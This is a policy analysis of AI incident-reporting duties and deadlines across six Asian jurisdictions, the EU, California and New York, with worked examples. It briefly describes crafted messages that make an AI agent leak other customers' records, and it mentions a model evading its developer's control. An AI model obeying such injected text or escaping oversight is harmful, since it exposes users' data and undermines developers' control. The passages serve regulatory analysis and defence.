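Many companies buy their AI agents, so the vendor is often the first to see an attack. In China, contracts with security and maintenance firms must require them to report incidents promptly. This rule probably covers a vendor that monitors the agent and repairs its faults.

Suppose the food-delivery firm's vendor notices the attack at 09:00 on Monday, and its contract gives it 24 hours to tell customers. If it tells the firm at 09:00 on Tuesday, China's four-hour deadline probably starts only then, when the firm learns of the attack. If the vendor operates in India, it has its own duty to report there, and that report was due at 15:00 on Monday. CERT-In could therefore contact the firm about the attack before the vendor does. If the vendor rents its model from a developer that also has 24 hours to report, the firm may learn of an attack two days after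 the developer does.

"Prompt" or "without undue delay" is too vague for a firm that faces a four-hour limit. A useful contract would cover at least these points:

- **Timing.** The vendor reports a suspected incident within an hour or two, at any time of day, without waiting to confirm it.
- **Facts.** The vendor supplies the number of affected people by country, or the logs from which the firm can count them.
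- **Control.** The firm can switch off the agent or its access to customer data without the vendor's permission.
- **Disclosure.** The firm can pass the vendor's technical information to regulators, despite any confidentiality clause.
- **The chain.** The vendor imposes the same limits on the model developer and any hosting company.

A vendor with hundreds of customers will resist such terms. It may see suspicious requests every day, and warning customers about each one would send them too many false alarms. The contract can reduce this problem by specifying which events require a warning, such as any sign that the agent has shown one customer's data to another. It can also state that an early warning is not an admission of fault. A multinational with millions of users might be able to negotiate these terms with a large AI company, but the pharmacy in the earlier examples would have little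 power to do so.

The contract should also cover harm that does not involve a data leak. For example, other customers may complain to the vendor that the agent is giving dangerous advice about allergies. Apart from Vietnam's general duties on serious incidents, no law in the six countries clearly requires the vendor to tell the food-delivery firm, so the firm may find out only if the contract requires the vendor to report such complaints.

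### When the reports get in each other's way

**Early reports will often be wrong.** Coupang first told about 4,500 customers in South Korea that it had exposed their data, and raised the number to 33.7 million nine days later. A company that reports within hours can make its early figures less misleading by labelling them as estimates, giving a range, and stating when it expects a better figure. China's heavier penalties for false reporting should not apply to an honest estimate that later rises, but they might apply to a low figure that the company had reason to doubt.

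**What a firm reports to one regulator can be used as evidence by another.** If the firm tells China that it became aware of the attack at 09:00 on Monday, it cannot easily tell Singapore's PDPC, which asks for a full chronology, that it learned of it on Tuesday. The firm would also describe the same attack as an illegal intrusion in South Korea, a wrongful purpose in Japan and a violation of data protection rules in Vietnam. All three descriptions can be true, but the Vietnamese one may suggest that the firm itself did wrong. The core report should therefore contain only facts, the legal descriptions should appear only in the annexes, and one person should check every version against the same timeline.

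**A company cannot always send evidence abroad.** A central team in Singapore would want the agent's full logs, but Chinese law treats financial account details as sensitive personal data. Under rules from March 2024, a company generally needs a CAC security assessment before it sends abroad sensitive data on 10,000 or more people in a calendar year, and this leak involves 1.2 million. The rules exempt emergencies in which the transfer is necessary to protect people's lives, health or property. The firm could try to rely on this exemption while tracing stolen bank details, but it would have to show that it needed the raw records rather than a summary.

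China's case against Dior began with a leak and turned to transfers of customer data overseas. Huld cites it as an example of how an incident report can lead to a wider investigation. If the food-delivery firm's Singapore team detected the theft by reading Chinese customers' conversations, the firm's report to the CAC may reveal that the conversations had left China. The firm should therefore settle the legal basis for such monitoring before any incident.

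China's data security and personal data laws forbid companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval, but India's CERT-In can order a company to provide information and assistance after an incident. If a company keeps Chinese and Indian customers' conversations in one database, sending CERT-In a log file could break Chinese law. Keeping separate logs for each country would avoid this conflict and make it easier to count the victims.

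Vietnam's Personal Data Protection Law, by contrast, generally requires a company to file an impact assessment with the Ministry of Public Security within 60 days of first sending personal data abroad. A firm that already sends customer data to Singapore should have one, but the assessment may not cover the foreign investigators hired on Monday afternoon. In that case, the firm would have to update it while notifying the same ministry of the breach.

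In both countries the simplest solution is to analyse the records locally and send only the results abroad. A result such as "An attacker took the names and bank details of 20,000 people between 1 and 7 December" contains no personal data. This requires investigators in each country, or at least a way for local staff to run the central team's searches.

**One country may forbid a notice that another requires.** Singapore's police or the PDPC can forbid a company to notify victims there, for example to protect an investigation. Suppose that on Tuesday they tell the firm not to notify the 600 customers. The firm must still meet Thursday's South Korean deadline, and the 40,000 notices it sends there will reveal the attack. South Korea allows a delay while a company takes urgent steps to stop the leak from spreading, but not for a foreign police investigation. The firm should tell the Singapore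 police about the Thursday deadline at once, so that they can contact their Korean counterparts or speed up their work. It can also leave the investigation out of the Korean notice, which is meant to help victims protect themselves.

**A report can reveal a flaw that attackers can still exploit.** China asks companies to report leads, including the attacker's methods and the vulnerabilities involved. For an AI agent, the vulnerability may be a few sentences of text that anyone could copy and that may work on every agent built on the same model. The vendor may need weeks to fix it. Sending the exact wording to eight recipients on the first day makes a leak more likely, but refusing to describe the attack would prevent regulators from warning others.

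The firm can describe the method in general terms, such as "crafted messages made the agent retrieve other customers' records", and immediately tell the vendor the exact wording of the messages. It can offer regulators the details through a secure channel if they need them. This also protects trade secrets, which might include the agent's hidden instructions or the vendor's system design. Regulators seldom need these secrets to judge how many people are at risk, but they may need them to find the cause, and the firm cannot expect to withhold them from a formal investigation.

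### Why governments keep their own rules

Cybersecurity agencies such as the CAC and CERT-In want reports so they can contain and investigate attacks, while data protection authorities care more about whether victims are warned. A report designed for one purpose is not ideal for another, and a single deadline would suit some purposes badly.

Sovereignty is the other reason. Wilton Park's *Enhancing international cooperation on cyber regulation* (2026), the report of a meeting held with the British government, explains that citizens expect their own government to answer for national and economic security. Countries also face different threats and tolerate different levels of risk. Governments may therefore share the contents of incident reports with partners only when those partners need to know, so the food-delivery firm cannot assume that telling one regulator about a flaw will warn the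 others.

The industry argues that differing rules waste the time of people who should be stopping the attack. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Advancing international alignment in cybersecurity regulation to strengthen collective resilience*, a statement from a group of technology companies, asks governments to agree on minimum definitions, thresholds and timelines for incident reports, while leaving room for national additions. Hogeveen and colleagues make a similar argument for the Indo-Pacific. They find that Australia, Japan, South Korea and Indonesia largely agree on principles and differ mainly in implementation. They add that the burden falls hardest on small firms.

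The rules are already converging on a 72-hour deadline, which appears in Vietnam, South Korea and India's coming rule. The GDPR's influence helps to explain this. Hogan Lovells observes that Asian countries have upgraded their laws by "cherry-picking" from the GDPR, including its breach notification duties. But each country has kept its own trigger for notification.

Evans and Noro favour moving other rules toward the 72-hour window, which gives most companies time to verify an incident and assess its effects. In the worked example, this would give the firm another 68 hours in China and 66 in India. The authorities there would lose early warning of an attack that might still be under way, and the firm would still have to fill in as many forms. A better compromise would be a short alert within hours, followed by a fuller report after 72 hours on a form with the same main fields everywhere.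 Agreement on when the clock starts would also help, since companies and regulators now argue about it case by case.

Governments are unlikely to adopt identical rules, but participants at Wilton Park suggested that they could choose from a common list of requirements and align about 80 percent of them. Participants also noted that AI might handle repetitive paperwork but can't resolve conflicting rules or decide what a company should report. For the food-delivery firm, software could fill in eight forms from one set of facts, but a person would still have to decide whether 20,000 stolen bank details count as significant damage under Vietnam's rules.

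### How much do the differences cost?

Nobody has measured what these differences cost companies in the six jurisdictions. The available figures cover other places or other problems. OECD's *Towards international coherence of cybersecurity regulations* cites a projected €31.2 billion a year for complying with NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, and €200,000 to €500,000 for a medium-sized company to reach full compliance. Most of that money would pay for security measures that uniform rules would also require, so the figures are a poor measure of what differences between countries cost.

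A more relevant figure in the OECD's paper comes from a US government consultation, in which some security chiefs reported that compliance takes 30 to 50 percent of their time. But the respondents chose to take part, and most of their complaints concerned overlapping American rules. BizTechReports' *Over 60% of Asia/Pacific Enterprises See Regulatory Disruption to IT Operations* (2025) covers the right region, but its headline figure, from the market research company IDC, combines rules on data storage, privacy and AI without isolating incident reporting.

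The OECD acknowledges that no study has directly measured how fragmented cybersecurity rules affect innovation. Participants at Wilton Park recommended a rigorous analysis of what misaligned rules cost, which suggests that they did not have one. Much of the writing in favour of harmonisation also has industry support. Microsoft backed both the work by Evans and Noro and the report by Hogeveen and colleagues. That does not make their argument wrong, and the worked example supports part of it, because the firm would write the same facts eight times while its engineers were still investigating the attack.

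The example also suggests that the extra work may be modest for a large, well-prepared company. Once the firm has counted victims by country and written a report for China, India's report two hours later needs much less work. An unprepared firm has far more to do, because on the first morning it has to find local lawyers, learn the thresholds and search for the logs. A useful study would record the staff hours spent on each filing after real incidents, then separate the work that any single rule would require from the work added only by differences between the rules. Companies have these records because their lawyers usually bill by the hour.

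## Is a common form of AI incident reporting emerging?

Countries increasingly describe AI incidents in similar terms, but they have not agreed on deadlines and have barely begun to exchange reports. Convergence could mean defining AI incidents alike, using the same deadlines and form, or sharing reports between regulators, and any of these can happen without the others. If Vietnam and Japan both classified the June overdose as a serious incident, the pharmacy could still have three days to report it in one country and 30 in the other, and neither ministry would see the report made to the other.

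### The OECD's 29 criteria

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the most developed candidate for a shared form in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. It has 29 criteria for describing an incident and builds on the OECD's definitions of AI incidents and hazards. They began with 88 criteria from four sources, including a public database of AI incidents and the OECD's portal on product recalls. They kept ten that appear in at least three of the sources and added 19 that they judged essential.

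Only seven criteria are mandatory. To report the June overdose, the pharmacy would have to give a title, a description, its own role, supporting material such as the chat log, the type of harm, its severity, and the link between the assistant and the injury. For the link, it could choose "contributing factor" instead of "direct cause", which would let it report before anyone knows whether the patient's weak heart also played a part.

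The date, the country, the name and version of the AI system, and the companies behind it are optional, so a report can be complete without identifying the product. This suits a public database, because an injured customer may not know which model answered the question, but regulators need the product's name to tell whether two pharmacies had the same fault. The 29 criteria also omit when the company learned of the harm and do not distinguish preliminary from final reports. An authority that enforces a deadline would have to add both. Perset and colleagues expect such changes and describe the framework as a complement to national rules.

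The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents has seen little adoption. Its policy database entry, *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, lists the framework as active and non-binding, and none of the six jurisdictions has based a legal duty on it. The 2025 paper's acknowledgements list contributors from India, Japan and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, but nobody identified as representing Vietnam, China or South Korea. Vietnam, the only one of the six with a broad binding duty, is not an OECD member.

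Europe has shown the clearest official interest in a common form of reporting. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* describes the EU's approach to serious AI incidents as seeking alignment with the OECD framework. If the EU's final template uses the OECD's categories, companies that sell in Europe will have a practical reason to use them to record incidents elsewhere.

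### Hiroshima and ASEAN

The "reporting framework" of the G7's Hiroshima Process is a questionnaire in which AI developers describe how they identify risks, secure their systems and govern their work. According to the OECD, the process began in May 2023 under Japan's G7 presidency, and the framework followed in February 2025. Companies do not use the framework to report accidents, and a developer could complete it without listing any injuries. It may still help regulators, since a company that has publicly described its incident procedures will find it harder to explain why it has none.

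The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which Vietnam and Singapore belong, published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024 and extended it to generative AI in 2025. The extension covers the same nine areas as Singapore's 2024 framework, including incident reporting, but sets no common reporting deadline. Vietnam has since made reporting compulsory while Singapore has kept it voluntary, and both choices are compatible with the guide.

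### What finance agreed on, and what it left out

Financial regulators faced a similar problem earlier. Banks that operate in many countries report the same outage to several authorities in different formats. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, responded with a standard format called FIRE. China, India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore are FSB members.

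The FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) defines 87 items of information, of which 39 are optional and 48 are essential in at least one reporting phase (initial, intermediate or final). A bank's first report can therefore be short, and later ones can add the cause and the lessons. A machine-readable version lets software check and transmit the reports.

The FSB deliberately left out common triggers and deadlines, which are much harder to agree on than reporting fields. A bank that uses FIRE in Singapore still has one hour to report a serious IT incident, and another country can allow a day. Each authority decides whether to accept the format, in full or in part. The working group took 18 months and estimated that more than 80 percent of the items would need little or moderate effort to design.

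The FSB notes that firms could use FIRE as a common record and translate it into each authority's form, even if no jurisdiction adopted it. This is close to the core report with national annexes that a multinational in Asia would need. FIRE is also flexible enough for companies outside finance, although the FSB did not design it mainly for them.

FIRE's definition of an operational incident leaves a gap when applied to AI, because the incident must have an adverse impact on the reporting entity and require response and recovery. If a bank's AI adviser persuades a customer to put her savings into an unsuitable product, the customer suffers the loss while the bank's systems run normally. The bank could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report unless complaints start to damage it. The OECD's criteria are stronger here because they start with the harm and the people affected.

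The Bank for International Settlements' summary *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026) explains that authorities developed their reporting rules independently. Most AI regulators have no rules to reconcile yet. The FSB plans a workshop in 2027 to review how firms and authorities have used FIRE, which will provide the first good evidence on whether a voluntary format spreads.

### The European Union's rules

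The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 73* is the best-known binding duty to report AI harm. It requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The outer limits run from awareness:

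- two days for a widespread infringement of EU law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

Providers have more time to report a death than a power cut, probably because an outage is obvious at once, while linking a death to software takes investigation. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. A pharmacy's software supplier that immediately retrained the faulty assistant could break that rule, though it could still switch the assistant off.

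Article 73 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended provision on dates, everything outside the listed exceptions has applied since then. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. But the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 73 is in a different chapter.

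The reporting duty has therefore formally begun, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in one of the delayed sections. A provider can argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, so it has nothing to report. But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the duty as already applicable to AI in certain products under EU safety law. The provider's argument seems stronger for hiring tools and credit scoring. A maker of regulated products has more reason to report now, since it would lose little by doing so.

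Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, which they can meet by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signatories promise a first report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They also promise to update unresolved cases at least every four weeks and to file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

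Under the code, the reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. If a developer hears of an injury on 1 March and traces it to its model on 20 March, the 15 days end on 4 April. This is fair to a company several steps away from the patient, but it gives the company a reason to trace slowly. The code partly offsets this by requiring a report when the developer suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. It also commits signatories to search media reports and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and the businesses that build on their models to report problems. These commitments are a practical answer to the objection, raised against South Korea's draft notice, that developers may never hear of the harm.

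*Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), published on an independent website about the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, explains that developers may show compliance in ways other than following the code. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code may indicate which norms will shape expectations worldwide.

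The EU has also simplified who receives the reports. Under the Digital Omnibus, a provider that builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model reports serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, according to Orrick. For those companies, the AI Office replaces a set of national authorities. The six Asian jurisdictions don't have common institutions like the EU's.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the largest models. Under the section reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

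New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

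California and New York have gone further toward a common form than any pair of Asian jurisdictions. Both require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. A developer can send the same statement to both states but must still meet New York's deadline, so California's extra 12 days are of little use to a company subject to both laws.

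The shared definitions are narrow. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's amended text includes risks from a model that evades its developer's control, and lists unauthorised access to a model's weights first among its critical safety incidents. One customer hospitalised after bad dosing advice is far below the scale of a catastrophic risk. Even the Hugging Face intrusion fell short of California's threshold.

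### Vietnam's rule beside the others

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | First report | Start of the clock | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, AI Law and Decree 142 | Providers of any AI system, or the deployer if the provider is unreachable | Serious harm, and under the law also likely serious harm | 72 hours if urgent, otherwise five working days | Probably confirmation | In force, with grace periods for older systems |
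| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious harm | 2, 10 or 15 days | Awareness | Formally in force, but the high-risk classification starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Signatories with the most powerful models | Serious harm | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Awareness of the model's involvement | Operating; signing is voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Discovery | In force |
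| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determination or reasonable belief | Starts 1 January 2027 |

Vietnam's reporting duty has the broadest trigger and covers the most companies. A small pharmacy in Hanoi that puts its own name on an AI assistant has less time to report an ordinary serious incident than a multibillion-dollar developer has in California.

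The rules differ widely in how they would treat the June overdose. Vietnam would require a report, but Article 73 probably would not, even once the high-risk rules apply, because a pharmacy chatbot is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. If the chatbot counted as a medical device, Article 73 would cover only breaches of fundamental rights, and the device rules would cover injuries. The EU code might require the developer of the underlying model to report the case if the developer learned of it. California and New York would not require a report.

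Under Vietnam's decree, a report is not by default an admission of fault. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, reports that the European Commission takes the same position, but act legal doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

### Is 72 hours becoming the standard?

The number 72 is spreading, but it does not measure the same thing everywhere.

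| Rule | 72 hours, or three days, run from | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, personal data | Discovery | Notice to the Ministry of Public Security |
| Vietnam, urgent AI incidents | Probably confirmation | Preliminary report |
| South Korea, personal data | Learning of the leak | Report to the regulator and notice to the people affected |
| India, personal data, from May 2027 | Becoming aware | A detailed second report, after a first notice "without delay" |
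| Singapore, personal data | The company's conclusion that the breach is notifiable | Report to the PDPC |
| New York, AI, from January 2027 | Determination or reasonable belief | Report of a critical safety incident |

Four of these six rules concern leaked data, and the other two, from Vietnam and New York, concern AI. The two AI rules cover very different companies, and Vietnam's limit applies only to emergencies and loss of control. Even with the same number of hours to report the same accident, a developer in both places could have deadlines on different days, because Vietnam would count the hours from confirmation and New York might count them from an earlier reasonable belief that the accident had happened.

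Japan and China don't fit the pattern at all. Singapore fits it only nominally, because its deadline for reporting a data leak can fall weeks after South Korea's.

Fifteen days could equally be called the common deadline for AI incidents. It appears in Article 73, the EU code, California's law, Vietnam's decree and South Korea's guidelines. But in Europe and California it is the limit for a first report, while in Vietnam and South Korea it is the limit for the follow-up. A company that prepared one 15-day report for all of them would be on time in California but well past the deadline for a first report in Vietnam.

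A rule that states exactly when the reporting period starts would help companies more than another 72-hour deadline. New York's wording, "reasonable belief", is the most useful here because it prevents a company from waiting for certainty but gives it time to discard obvious false alarms. Singapore already uses similar words, "reason to believe", but only to start the assessment.

### How far the six have moved

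| | Definition of an AI incident | Deadline for reporting AI harm | Closest international model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | In law; close to the OECD's list, plus likely harm | Binding | None, though the risk tiers resemble the EU's |
| South Korea | In guidelines and a draft notice; actual harm only | 24 hours, not binding | California's focus on the largest models |
| China | Ten categories in a non-binding guide | None specific to AI harm | Its own draft at the ITU |
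| Japan | None in law | None | The Hiroshima Process |
| Singapore | None in law | None | The OECD's work and ASEAN's guide |
| India | None in law, though CERT-In's list covers attacks on AI systems | None, except for attacks and leaks | The OECD's work |

Definitions have converged the most. Vietnam, the EU and the OECD all include harm to health, property, the environment, rights and essential systems in theirs. South Korea and California both single out models trained with around 10^26 operations or more. The main disagreement is over near misses, which Vietnam's law can count as serious incidents and the OECD's scale would record as hazards. A database that combined Vietnamese and European reports of "serious incidents" would make Vietnam look more dangerous than it is.

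China's categories may work against a common form of reporting, because its guide includes breaches of content rules. If the draft that Chinese bodies submitted to the ITU resembles that guide, and ITU members accept it, there will be two international vocabularies, and only one would class an AI answer containing a banned political joke as an incident.

The other moves of 2026, such as Vietnam's portal and South Korea's draft notice, were domestic. None of the six countries appears to have published an agreement to exchange AI incident reports with another country, or a plan for a database shared between governments.

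Sharing reports also requires a counterpart in the other country, which better diplomacy would not provide. If Vietnam's science ministry learned that an AI assistant sold across Asia was recommending fatal doses, South Korea's science ministry would be an obvious contact. Japan, Singapore and India have no authority that receives reports of harm that involved no leak or attack, so Vietnamese officials would have to guess whether to contact a health ministry, a consumer agency or a digital agency.

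Two existing networks could be used to share a warning about a dangerous AI assistant, but neither is meant to handle the reports that companies must file by law. The six countries' cyber emergency teams belong to APCERT, a regional network through which they exchange technical warnings about attacks. Japan, South Korea and Singapore also belong to an international network of government bodies that test AI models.

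The OECD's portal on product recalls may be a better precedent. It brings together recall notices from authorities in 47 jurisdictions, with 16 pieces of information on each recall. It works partly because recalls are already public, while most AI incident reports are not. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and Vietnam's AI Law does not list them among the information its portal publishes.

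California offers a compromise by requiring its emergency office to publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with names removed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. Vietnamese and South Korean regulators could publish similar summaries without a treaty. They would need to use the same categories to make their totals comparable, and the OECD's list of harm types would be good enough.

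### The case for converging

The best argument for a common form of reporting is that companies in different countries buy from the same vendors. As with the test intrusions of 2026, no single authority may see enough cases to recognise a shared fault. Suppose an assistant has two million users in each of the six countries, and a fault in it injures one user in a million. Each regulator would see about two cases, which could easily look like bad luck, while the six together would see about 12.

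Perset and colleagues also argue that countries should align before they build their reporting systems, because changing the systems afterward would be costly and inefficient. This argument applies well to Japan, Singapore and India, which have no mandatory scheme to replace. It applies less to Vietnam, where the portal already exists, though adding a few fields to an online form is cheap.

The trade argument for a common form is that a small vendor can learn one form but not six. FSB (2025) made a similar case for FIRE, citing the burden on firms that work in several jurisdictions. That burden is still mostly hypothetical for AI harm in Asia, because only Vietnam has a general binding duty to report it. The argument will matter when more countries legislate.

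### The case against, and what has happened so far

Governments could share reports of injuries without sharing reports of attacks. Security agencies have good reasons to keep attack reports at home, and officials in Beijing or New Delhi will not send details of an unfixed security flaw to a rival government. Those reasons hardly apply to a wrongly refused loan or an overdose, since a notice that a named assistant doubled doses of blood thinner contains no secret that a foreign army could use.

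Competition for AI investment has had more influence on the rules. Vietnam relaxed its draft deadlines before adopting them, South Korea suspended fines, and the EU postponed the classification on which its reporting duty depends. A government that is alone in requiring reports may fear that developers will launch elsewhere. That fear is also a reason to coordinate, since no country would be at a disadvantage if all of them required the same short report of deaths and serious injuries. So far, governments have softened their own rules instead of coordinating.

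The remaining objection is that regulators want reports for different purposes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that scholars broadly support incident reporting but propose systems whose designs and goals differ and sometimes conflict. A system for learning from incidents works best with many reports, including near misses, and little risk of punishment, while one for holding companies to account needs names, evidence and penalties. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists early warning, accountability, corrective action and transparency among the purposes of the EU's reporting duty, which are hard to serve with a single form.

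Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the sceptics on deadlines and sharing. Each government that wrote a rule chose its own trigger, and the closest match is between two American states. The evidence supports the optimists on vocabulary, because the OECD's categories now overlap heavily with laws that governments wrote separately.

Asian governments could copy a clause in California's law without agreeing on a single deadline. The state's emergency office may designate federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's, and a developer that declares it will follow those rules then counts as complying with the state's. The clause covers only US federal rules. A similar clause in South Korea's final notice could let a developer that has already reported an incident to Vietnam's ministry send the same report to South Korea's ministry, provided it arrived within South Korea's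 time limit. The two ministries would need to agree on the report's fields but could keep their own triggers and deadlines.
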